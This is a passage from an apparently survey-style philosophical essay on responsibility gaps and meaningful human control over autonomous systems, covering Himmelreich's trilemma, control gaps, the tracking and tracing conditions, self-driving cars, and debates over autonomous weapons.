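- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

One way to still hold the commander responsible for the bombing is to adopt a less demanding definition of control, such as "guidance control", proposed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this definition, the commander seems to control the bombing.

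Others deny that responsibility requires control. Some accept that luck can affect what a person is responsible for, so the commander may be responsible for a bad result that nobody could have controlled. Others base responsibility on what an outcome reflects about a person's judgements and attitudes. On that view, a commander who sent a weapon into a crowded area without much thought is responsible for the deaths because they reflect how little the commander cared. A third group bases responsibility on an earlier choice. Drunk drivers who can't control their cars well are still responsible for a crash because they controlled whether to drink before driving. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* starts from a similar idea and proposes allocating responsibility according to "prerequisite control" and the personal benefit that people expected.

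Champagne and Tonkens (2015) go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggesting that somebody could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This would give others someone to blame, but Sparrow's condition is that they can *justly* hold that person responsible, and a volunteer may still be a scapegoat. The agreement seems fair only if the officer has control over the weapon, through the power to refuse to send it or to limit what it does.

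Himmelreich gives up the last claim. He argues that people have a clear intuition that the commander is answerable, but a much less clear one about what the commander is answerable for. "You are responsible for his death" may be an ordinary way of saying that somebody took a risk they now have to justify. Giving up the claim lets him accept nearly everything his opponents say about control and still reject their conclusion.

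The trilemma is not specific to weapons, or even to artificial intelligence, since the machine in Random Killing could be a spinning wheel connected to two guns. *Responsibility gaps and technology (2025)* similarly attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

### Is control over the risk trivial?

"The weapon bombs some target or none" is true whatever happens, even if the weapon is never deployed. Read literally, it fails Himmelreich's test, because it would also be true without the commander's order. He addresses this in a footnote by including the weapon's deployment in the outcome. The commander then controls whether the weapon is deployed and bombs some target or none. But "bombs some target or none" adds nothing to "is deployed". In the same sense, a person who throws a message in a bottle into the sea controls whether the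 bottle goes in and either reaches somebody or doesn't.

Himmelreich's probabilistic outcome, as he words it, cannot distinguish good weapons from bad ones. A commander with an extremely accurate drone and one whose drone fires almost at random both control whether their drone goes out and either bombs something or bombs nothing. Both pass this test equally well, so it is of little use as a standard for how much control people must keep.

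Himmelreich's other wording, control over "a risk of harm", is more promising because a risk can be larger or smaller. If a drone has a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly attacking somebody on a mission, a commander who can only send it or leave it behind must choose between that risk and none. If the commander can also limit the drone to an hour, or to a stretch of empty desert, the options may include risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. That commander has more control over the risk in a sense that matters, because the choice is finer and includes levels that might be acceptable. The commander also needs to know roughly what the figures are, in order to tell which option carries which risk.

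Zero risk, the bottom of this scale, is often unrealistic. Himmelreich limits his claim to cases where leaving the weapon behind carries no risk of harm, but in a war the alternative may be artillery or infantry, which also kill the wrong people. The commander then has to choose between risks and answer for choosing one over the others.

People can also control whether a risk exists while having very little control over what happens next. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe this as a paradox of modern technology, which gives people more control over nature and society but also creates risks they can hardly control. In relation to delegation, *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A commander may control the mission but have little control over individual targets.

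#### How unlikely can a possible outcome be?

Himmelreich does not say how improbable an event can be and still be part of the outcome that the commander controls. Logically there is no limit, because "some target" includes even a hospital in a neighbouring country that the drone bombs because of a fault nobody has imagined. If the commander controls the risk of that event too, almost nothing that follows from an order is outside their control.

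A commander's control over a risk could be limited by what the commander can foresee. Himmelreich thinks that a commander can easily foresee that a weapon may hit the wrong target, because neither people nor machines are perfect at telling targets apart. He also thinks that people have to meet higher standards of foresight when more is at stake, and that armed forces will test weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. But to judge a risk, a commander has to know whether to expect a mistake once in 20 missions or once in 20,000, and not just that one might happen. Tests may not reveal this, just as they missed the fault that affected F-22s at the international date line.

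He applies the same reasoning to a weapon that goes wrong by intending to kill illegitimate targets rather than by misidentifying them. He thinks the difference doesn't matter for the commander's control, because the commander took the risk either way. That seems right about the order, but one kind of failure may be much harder to estimate beforehand than the other.

### Answering for a risk and answering for a death

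Imagine two commanders who send out identical drones, with the same evidence and the same orders. One drone finds nothing, and the other kills twelve soldiers who were trying to surrender. Both commanders controlled the same risk, so if their responsibility comes only from that control, they are equally responsible. Himmelreich can accept this result because he does not claim that outcomes affect a person's responsibility. This result also explains why an investigator could reasonably question both commanders about whether the mission was too risky.

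Yet only one of the two commanders has twelve deaths to answer for. Himmelreich says that answerability may include a duty to apologise to the people harmed, and only that commander could have such a duty. Since the risks were equal, something else must explain the difference. Himmelreich says that control is only part of what makes somebody responsible, which leaves room for another explanation, but he does not supply one. The difference also matters to the people harmed. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* asks how victims can make sense of what has happened to them when a machine causes the harm, and the soldiers' families would probably want more than an explanation of the odds.

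Random Killing does not settle the matter because the killer has more control than the commander in Command 2. His machine always kills exactly one person, so he controls whether someone dies, but not who. The commander does not control even whether someone dies. Failed Rescue is a closer comparison in this respect, since the rescue might have gone well. But the climber would have died anyway, and everyone knew about the danger. The surrendering soldiers would have lived if the drone had stayed away, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

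The difficulty is greater given Himmelreich's own definition of a responsibility gap, which is that a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but a person who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. If the commander is responsible only for the risk, then nobody is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers, which looks like a gap. Himmelreich answers that "the commander is responsible for the bombing" can be true because the commander controlled the risk. That may be correct, but if the commander is responsible for the bombing after all, it is less clear that Himmelreich has rejected the last claim of the trilemma.

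Artillery poses a difficulty for Sparrow. If a just war required someone to control each particular death, artillery would be unjust, because a gunner does not control exactly where a shell lands. Himmelreich quotes Sparrow as accepting that a commander who fires long-range artillery remains responsible, and that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon if it were *merely* unpredictable. Sparrow must therefore think that a machine's choice of target breaks the link to the commander in a way that wind blowing a shell off course does not. Lack of control over the particular result can't explain the difference, because it is common to both cases.

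When a soldier wrongly shoots a prisoner, the soldier answers for the shot and the commander may answer for the order. Replacing the soldier with a machine removes the soldier's responsibility but not the commander's. Himmelreich compares the weapon to a subordinate soldier, and notes that the US Army makes commanders responsible for whatever their units do or fail to do. This argument refutes the claim that nobody is answerable when a machine chooses, but it doesn't show that as much responsibility remains as before.

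The reply also depends on having a commander. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that other AI cases lack anyone with a comparable role. If a self-driving car makes an error that its developers could not reasonably have predicted, the passenger in the back seat is not in the position of an officer who gave an order.

### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless or somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, is indirectly to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the concept of a responsibility gap, a case where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed, is incoherent. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to assign it, and a person can have a reason to do something only if it is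 possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it, and there is no gap.

The argument is valid, but it works only against people who say that blame *is* fitting. Under Himmelreich's definition, a person who did the same thing *would be* responsible, which does not imply that anybody has a reason to assign blame now. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks separately object that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult, and that nobody thinks something is missing when a child escapes blame. The comparison seems fair, but if a small child shot somebody, people would ask who had left the gun within reach.

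That is close to their own view of where blame usually lies. They distinguish a machine's operators from its "enablers", the people who design, build and regulate it. If a self-driving car causes an accident because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame even though none of them was near the road. Anyone who uses a machine in the hope of escaping blame is also to blame, because they set up the scheme. Sometimes nobody is to blame. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Society bears the loss, and nobody finds this paradoxical.

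Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, agrees that there is no gap in culpability but finds gaps in accountability and "active responsibility". Showing that somebody is to blame, or that nobody needs to be, may therefore not resolve other failures of responsibility.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is that a machine may be too dangerous. A machine has what they call a *control gap* when its risk of causing harm is above the morally acceptable level because it has less control over its behaviour than it should. People can have control gaps too. A drunk driver has one because alcohol makes the driver worse at noticing and responding to reasons for caution. If a careful, sober driver crashes because the sun was in her eyes, she doesn't have a control gap.

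A control gap may exist for years without an accident. Those who make and regulate the machine already have a duty to close it, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do so:

- give the machine full moral agency;
- let operators understand the machine and intervene, which is how they interpret meaningful human control;
- add safety barriers, which prevent accidents or limit the damage; or
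- restrict where and how people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

This distinguishes an accurate drone from an erratic one, which Himmelreich's account does not. A commander has the same control over whether either drone goes out, but only the erratic one is likely to have a control gap. This also shifts attention from the officer who gives the order to the people who decided, perhaps years earlier, how the drone would recognise a surrender.

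The account needs a standard for acceptable risk, and it is less convincing on this point. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, so a car that is safer than a human driver is not automatically acceptable. But they also say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was within the acceptable range. In the earlier example of the driver whose wheel comes off, a hidden flaw might make that type of wheel fail on one journey in every hundred. If neither the driver nor the manufacturer could have known, nobody would be to blame, but the risk would still be far too high. Blame depends on what people could have known, and the level of risk does not, so a blameless accident doesn't prove that the risk was acceptable.

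Closing a control gap also doesn't require putting a person in control, because "control" here refers to how well the *machine* governs what it does. A drone that never attacked the wrong people would have no control gap even if nobody could intervene, as with the neighbour's sealed timer. Of the four remedies, only the second directly gives an operator more say over what the machine does.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and replaces it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. The 2024 paper mentioned this difficulty but treated the supposed responsibility gap as something deeper. The concept of *control misalignment* concerns how control is distributed and is meant to help ensure that it is distributed properly.

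The drone that bombed the surrendering soldiers could involve both problems. Suppose a contractor set how certain the software had to be before it classified people as combatants, and the commander could neither see nor change this setting. The commander knew that enemy troops in the region had begun to surrender, but the contractor did not. After the bombing, investigators might need months to find out whose decision had led to it, which would be an epistemic responsibility gap. But the misalignment existed before the drone took off, because the person who knew about the surrenders did not control the setting. Identifying the contractor would close the responsibility gap but leave the misalignment in every other drone with the same software.

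## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

When enemy troops began to surrender, the drone's commander had a strong reason to hold fire. The drone bombed them anyway, because nothing in its software responded to that reason. Some philosophers think this failure to respond is what losing control means. On their view, people control a system when it behaves as it does because of their reasons, and would behave differently if those reasons changed.

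### Guidance control

The view grew out of Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for what they do. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the central idea with two cars. The first driver guides the car to the right but could have guided it to the left. The second driver also guides the car to the right, but a hidden fault in the steering would make it veer right even if the driver tried to turn any other way. The driver never tries, so the fault has no effect.

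Fischer calls the power to guide the car somewhere else *regulative control*, and only the first driver has it. Both drivers have *guidance control*, because both steer the car to the right. Neither would be steering it if a sneeze had jerked the wheel. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. He compares the second driver to a man in John Locke's example who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked.

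One could object that the man might at least have tried the door, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt designed cases without even that option. In these cases, someone is ready to interfere with a person's brain as soon as the person begins to lean towards a different choice, but never needs to, because the person makes the expected choice unprompted. Fischer thinks the person who makes the choice is responsible here too.

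By the greenhouse measure, the second driver has no control over whether the car goes right or left, since it goes right either way. The driver would fail Himmelreich's test of robust tracking control for the same reason. But the driver does have guidance control, which depends on how the turn actually came about.

It has two parts. The first concerns the "mechanism" behind an action, which is Fischer's term for the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must respond to reasons, so that a person using it would recognise good reasons in many situations and act on them in at least some. These other situations only serve to test the mechanism, and the person doesn't need to be able to bring them about. Someone with agoraphobia may fail this part if they can see that a person in the street needs help but cannot make themselves go outside.

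Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. Victims of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but the reasoning isn't theirs. By contrast, someone who knowingly tosses a coin to settle an important matter has made the coin toss their own method and is responsible for the result.

Because the test covers many situations, a person can pass it even if they could not have recognised the one reason that mattered in the actual situation. This is a weakness, since most people would hesitate to blame that person.

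### The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the theory to machines by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. The theory they chose allows people to be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes. If responsibility required a special human power to escape such causes, handing any decision to a machine might remove responsibility for it.

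Their *tracking condition* replaces the first part of guidance control. It requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switches off, believing he has won this year's match. Rain had interrupted that match, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's match as well. The viewer's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

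A machine can also be right without tracking what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new pictures correctly. It did this by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The condition requires human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They may belong to the user, designers or legislators. A system can also track bad reasons, so the two philosophers regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system.

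The *tracing condition* replaces ownership. It requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. This person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the reasoning that traces a drunk driver's responsibility back to the choice to drink and apply it to several people at once. A pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system should check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If designers have made that check impossible, the responsibility may trace back to them.

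Neither condition limits how much a machine may do by itself or how far in advance a person may act. A highly autonomous system may meet the tracking condition better than a simple one, because it can detect and respond to more of the facts people care about. Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser is in the loop for every shot, but the system may still meet neither condition.

### A partly automated car

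*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can usually complete a whole trip without help. It stays in its lane, reacts to other vehicles and interacts with pedestrians. The driver must remain alert and take over when an alarm sounds, but does not have to hold the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do on its own.

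Suppose a driver is late and wants to go through a village at twice the speed limit, but the car keeps to the limit. This doesn't violate the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should follow society's traffic rules, not an individual driver's interpretation of them. A car can therefore be under meaningful human control even when it doesn't do what the person inside wants.

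The car must also respond to the facts. In 2016 a driver died when a car in automated mode hit a large white truck that its software had classified as sky. Everyone involved had a reason to want the car to stop. Yet the same software might have responded correctly to thousands of other trucks, so it is unclear whether one such error means a car fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not be perfect and that designers may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, but they don't propose a figure.

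Changing the road can help a self-driving car meet the tracking condition as much as changing the car can. A car that can't safely interact with cyclists and pedestrians may still meet the condition if it drives in a separate lane where it never encounters them.

The tracing condition is harder for this car to meet. The driver may know that others will hold them responsible for a crash, but overestimate the car's abilities because of the advertising. The engineers may know exactly when the software fails, but assume that the driver is watching and will answer for the consequences. In that case, nobody both understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does, so the car fails the condition even though the driver can steer and brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders.

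Better training and licensing could give the driver the missing half. But the two philosophers also want evidence on whether drivers are able and motivated to supervise the car in practice. If they aren't, a rule that makes them responsible won't put the car under meaningful human control.

### Between actions and outcomes

Unlike control over actions, this kind of control does not require the person to perform any of the steps. It depends on why the system produced the result as well as on the result itself, which distinguishes it from control over outcomes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may achieve worthy goals efficiently and still not be under meaningful human control.

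Control as responsiveness to human reasons and control over outcomes often lead to the same conclusion about whether a person has control, if the intended outcome is described fully enough and the system must achieve it under varying conditions. Suppose a driver wants to be home by six, and an automated car achieves this by passing dangerously close to a cyclist. The driver gets home on time, but the car did not respond to the cyclist's safety. A defender of control over outcomes could answer that the driver really intended to get home by six without endangering anybody, so the car did not achieve the intended outcome either.

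They still disagree about *whose* control matters. Suppose the neighbour's greenhouse has a sealed thermostat instead of a sealed timer. It closes the vent on cold nights and opens it on warm ones, because the previous owner wanted to protect the seedlings. It responds to the weather and to a sensible human reason, and the previous owner may have understood it fully. It could therefore meet both conditions, although the neighbour can't change what it does. Being unable to change the system may be acceptable for traffic rules, which individual drivers are not supposed to change, but the neighbour would have good grounds to complain.

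### Autonomous weapons and Wood's objections

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that the autonomous weapons of the time would fail the tracking condition in an unstructured environment without human supervision. They argued that such weapons could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires about military necessity, legitimate targets and proportionate force. The weapons also could not adapt to everything that matters on a battlefield, where they may have to distinguish civilians who seem to have joined an armed resistance from other civilians.

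The two philosophers also doubted that commanders would meet the tracing condition. A general would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, and the chance that the enemy could tamper with its software. Official procedures can require this assessment but can't guarantee that the general will succeed. Future weapons might still meet both conditions if the technology and training improve and armed forces restrict the weapons to suitable operations.

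Wood objects that the tracking condition demands too much. In his example, his smart thermostat cools the room to suit his sweater, but a colleague is visiting that day who has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to his moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood thinks that he still controls the thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that he simply forgot about his colleague.

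Wood makes a similar point about a gun. Someone who fires blindly into the air doesn't control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Wood argues that if meaningful human control required control over where each bullet lands, a gust of wind that moved a bullet off course would remove that control, and people could have it only in good weather. He adds that no international law requires a weapon to track reasons, since weapons aren't legally expected to make decisions.

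The objection about wind is the easiest to answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability, so an ordinary gust need not matter. If the wind were strong enough to make the bullet's path unpredictable, it would matter, but a careful soldier would then have a reason not to shoot.

The thermostat is a harder case. If its dial is within reach, Wood and the thermostat together can respond to the colleague's illness, because Wood can turn up the heat. The tracking condition applies to the whole system, including Wood, so the thermostat itself doesn't need to understand medicine. But suppose Wood can change the setting only in the morning, and the colleague calls at noon to announce the visit. Neither Wood nor the thermostat can then respond by making the room warmer. Wood would presumably say that the thermostat is still under his control because it is carrying out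 his instruction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that he has causal control but not the kind that responds to reasons.

The disagreement is mostly about the word "control". Wood's examples show that people can control a device, in an ordinary sense, without the device tracking moral reasons. The two philosophers can accept this, because their conditions apply only to *meaningful* control. Both sides can also agree that Wood is to blame if he knew about the visit in the morning and forgot it. They still disagree about whether control of a weapon is good enough if its instruction can't change when the facts do. Wood thinks it can be, provided people set suitable limits before releasing the weapon.

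His point about the law is stronger. A commander who sends a weapon into an empty desert may already have done all the legal reasoning, so the weapon may not need to do any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven should accept this, given what they say about separate lanes for cars. So a weapon's inability to reason about the law does not by itself show that it is outside meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's own reasons, although these are the wrong ones. They can therefore agree with Wood that people can control a weapon while misusing it. But they also criticise autonomous weapons for failing to track the reasoning that the law requires, and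 this weapon can't track that reasoning either. Whether it meets the condition seems to depend on whether "reasons" means the commander's actual reasons or the ones the commander ought to follow.

### Which reasons should a system track?

Veluwenkamp identified this ambiguity in 2022. A *motivating reason* is a person's own reason for acting, such as a belief combined with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person knows about it. Suppose a driver tells an automated car to take a bridge because they believe it is the quickest way home, but the bridge has collapsed. The driver has a motivating reason to take the bridge and an overwhelming normative reason not to.

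Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should refer to normative reasons, whereas other researchers had mostly interpreted it in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. His argument is that the condition is based on the theory of guidance control, and this kind of control requires the ability to respond to normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction, for example, respond to their motivating reasons. They want the drug, believe that taking it will satisfy the desire, and take it. They lack control because they can't respond to the normative reasons to stop.

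This seems right about the bridge, but it changes the conclusion about the unlawful attack. The weapon did what the commander wanted but did not respond to the strongest reasons against the attack, so it would now fail the tracking condition. The commander would still be responsible because of the tracing condition.

Veluwenkamp reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility with a different argument. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they apply equally to everybody. On these theories, if a child runs into the road, the driver, the engineer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to stop, so the car's response to that reason can't show which of them was in control. Researchers who want tracking to identify the responsible person could reject such theories, or return to motivating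 reasons and find another justification for the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

That solution leaves the tracking condition with little to do with human control. A car that always responded correctly to the moral facts would meet it even if nobody could influence the car, so only the tracing condition would still require a human being. The tracking condition would then measure roughly what Hindriks and Veluwenkamp measure with a control gap, which is how well the machine governs its own behaviour.

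### Using the account in design

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to make a car "track the relevant moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties that designers can work on:

- **A moral operational design domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can operate. Designers should also specify where it *ought* to operate, and keep it within those limits.
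- **Compatible representations.** The person and the machine need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. A crash may follow if the driver's behaviour assumes that the car is steering while the car's software assumes that the driver is.
- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver whom the car alerts at the last second has the authority to take over but not the ability.
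- **Explicit links to human decisions.** People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to trace any result back to the decisions behind it.

The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires records that others can inspect. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They do not specify how much of each property a system needs, although each is a matter of degree.

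The four properties mostly concern people and machines that work together. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, adds more of the people who influence a machine from a distance. His framework has three levels. The central level contains the machine, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle level contains the designers, the people who train users, and the machine's operating environment. The outer level contains governments, regulators and the wider society.

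To apply the framework, a design team first identifies everyone at each level. It then works out who can control the machine during use, who can influence it from further away, and how they do so. The team also has to establish how the design will take account of people's reasons and how to check that the machine acts in line with those reasons. In one of Calvert's examples, a hospital uses AI to diagnose patients. The framework would require a clear decision about whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. A physician might have to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the system might alert staff when its confidence is low.

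Calvert treats control as something that people have to maintain after a system enters service. Drivers learn from experience, and some cars may too. Manufacturers can send new software, and regulators can change the rules. These changes can conflict. An update that helps a car recognise pale trucks improves tracking. But if it also changes when the car brakes, the driver's understanding of the car may no longer be accurate, which weakens tracing, so the manufacturer would have to explain the change to the driver.

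Calvert admits that his framework captures tracing better than tracking. A team can list the people involved and test what they know, and he and his colleagues have developed a way to score how far each person can exert meaningful control over an automated car. But tracking requires the team to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for every system, and measurement methods still tend to be specific to one field. If Veluwenkamp is right that the reasons are normative, asking people what they want won't be enough to find them. Suryana's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), addresses tracking for cars.

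## A human decision in each attack, or limits set before release

If enemy troops begin to surrender, a commander who is still in contact with a weapon can order it to stop, but this is impossible after a planned loss of contact. Campaigners against autonomous weapons conclude that a person must decide on each attack. Defenders of the weapons reply that a commander can exercise all the control that matters by choosing, before release, when, where and against what the weapon will operate.

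### Control over individual attacks

In 2013, Article 36 asked for human control over "individual attacks". Roff gave the reasons for that wording in a 2016 paper for diplomats in Geneva, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which she wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36.

They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, much as in Horowitz and Scharre's light-bulb example, isn't control in any substantive sense. The person needs predictable and reliable technology, and accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. Somebody must also act while that information is current, and somebody must be accountable for the result.

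Roff and Moyes choose the attack as the unit for a legal reason. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do what they can to check that the target is military, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters wanted people to make these judgements one attack at a time, at the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements. An order from a distant headquarters to destroy the enemy's tanks would not be enough. A weapon must therefore not begin another attack unless a person has judged that attack separately and ordered it.

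The legal argument reflects a concern about how much commanders know when they use a weapon. A commander who sends a weapon to one road junction for ten minutes can find out fairly well who is there, but one who sends it across a province for a week can't. If the law treated that week as one attack, the commander could formally comply while knowing almost nothing about what the weapon would hit. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will lead people to interpret "attack" this broadly, and they want a requirement of human control to prevent it.

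Human Rights Watch also demands control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". It argues that recognising a lawful target can depend on a person's tone of voice or body language, and that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires judgement in each case. It adds that people may hold back because they feel how serious killing is, and that letting machines kill violates human dignity however well the machines perform.

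The remaining argument for requiring a human decision in each attack is that it makes unlawful attacks easier to punish. A commander who chooses when a weapon fires knows why it fired and could have stopped it, so a court can convict the commander of an unlawful attack. Himmelreich's reply to the responsibility gap, that commanders are answerable for the risks they take, doesn't fully answer this argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that war crimes require intent or knowledge. If a weapon makes an error that nobody foresaw, the commander may owe people an explanation and still be innocent of a crime.

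How much a person does in each attack can vary. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished five levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt with slight changes:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person watches and can veto.
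5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at the planning or activation stage, and nobody takes any further part.

The first three levels all require a human decision, but the person's task differs. Choosing among several targets requires comparing them, while approving one target only requires saying yes. At level 4, the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing, so a strict demand for a human decision in each attack would exclude it as well as level 5.

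### Control that ends at release

*Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the law and policy blog of the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross), presents the opposing view in its simplest form. The post does not represent the ICRC's official position. It argues that an autonomous weapon is a weapon connected to a computer running software that people wrote. Unless it malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. On this view, an army that uses such a weapon is choosing a decision process that people defined earlier over a decision that a person makes live, rather than a machine's decision over a human one.

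This seems right as a description of software, but it is too weak as an account of control. People also built the sealed timer in the neighbour's greenhouse, and the neighbour had no control over it. One reader of the post similarly asked whether a programmer's decision about how to write the software really corresponds to the weapon's later assessment that a particular object is a military target. The programmer may never have heard of the place where the weapon operates.

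The author's definition of *meaningful* control is more demanding. It requires whatever human or technical measures will ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, which may or may not include having a person in or on the loop. The author suggests that anyone who wants human involvement for other reasons, such as dignity, should argue for it as a separate requirement. That would make the debate clearer, because better software could meet a requirement about results but not one about who decides.

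In a 2016 article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, Sean Welsh distinguished the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules that the weapon follows, from the *firing loop*, in which a person or machine carries out those rules. A ship's crew that sets the firing rules for its Phalanx is in the policy loop, even if nobody approves each shot.

A weapon with a person in the firing loop still needs a policy for when it loses contact with that person. Welsh asked what Taranis, a British experimental drone, would do if it lost its satellite link in combat. Somebody has to decide in advance whether it should circle until the link returns or fly home.

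Wood thinks the policy loop is the one that matters for meaningful human control, and describes several ways to use it. The simplest is to limit the hardware. A weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away. The commander can also set the time and place of the mission, or have the weapon switch itself off after an hour.

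*Target parameters* then determine what the weapon will attack within those limits. A commander might upload a list of markings that identify what it must never strike, require several sensors to agree, or raise the confidence level the software must reach before it attacks. These measures reduce the number of things that can happen after release, but they don't put a person in or on the loop.

### The anti-tank weapon and the tractors

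Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or large farm machinery. He argues that a commander who knows this can still use the weapon away from farmland and construction sites, or at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are probably at home.

The following figures are invented to show how much these limits can achieve. Suppose the weapon's area contains ten tanks and some tractors. The weapon attacks and hits 90% of each, ignores everything else, and never runs out of ammunition. The commander can also add a camera that must confirm each target. Of the targets the other sensors pick out, the camera confirms 80% of the tanks and 5% of the tractors.

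| Invented case | Tanks hit | Tractors hit | Tractors as a share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 20 tractors | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| Night, 1 tractor | 9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Day, 20 tractors, camera added | 7.2 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Night during harvest, 10 tractors | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The weapon recognises tanks no better at night than by day, but far fewer of its hits are mistakes. The commander gains control over the outcome just by choosing when to use the weapon. Using the camera achieves nearly the same by day, but the weapon then misses more tanks. The camera might be useless in fog or smoke, though. Wood gives a similar example of tanks on soft ground, which cause so little vibration that the commander may have to switch off the vibration sensor.

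The last row shows the same weapon and limits as the second row. The commander expected one tractor, but ten farmers were working through the night because it was harvest time. Half of the hits are now mistakes, and nobody can call the weapon back. Limits set before release therefore give the commander control over the outcome only to the extent that the forecast behind them is accurate.

Wood accepts that such mistakes will happen but denies that they show a lack of meaningful human control. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside, takes the risk, and still controls the grenade. Wood says that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion.

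That is true of full control, but his own method works by giving commanders *more* control over outcomes. And if understanding the weapon and accepting the risk are enough for meaningful control, a commander who knowingly released the weapon among 20 tractors would also have meaningful control. Other rules would have to forbid that mission, so on this view a requirement of "meaningful human control" would prohibit much less than the campaigners hoped.

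### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Wood does require competence. A *will-extending system* carries out an aim that a person has already formed, and that person understands the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and releases a weapon that can do this, each hit on an armoured vehicle follows from the soldier's decision.

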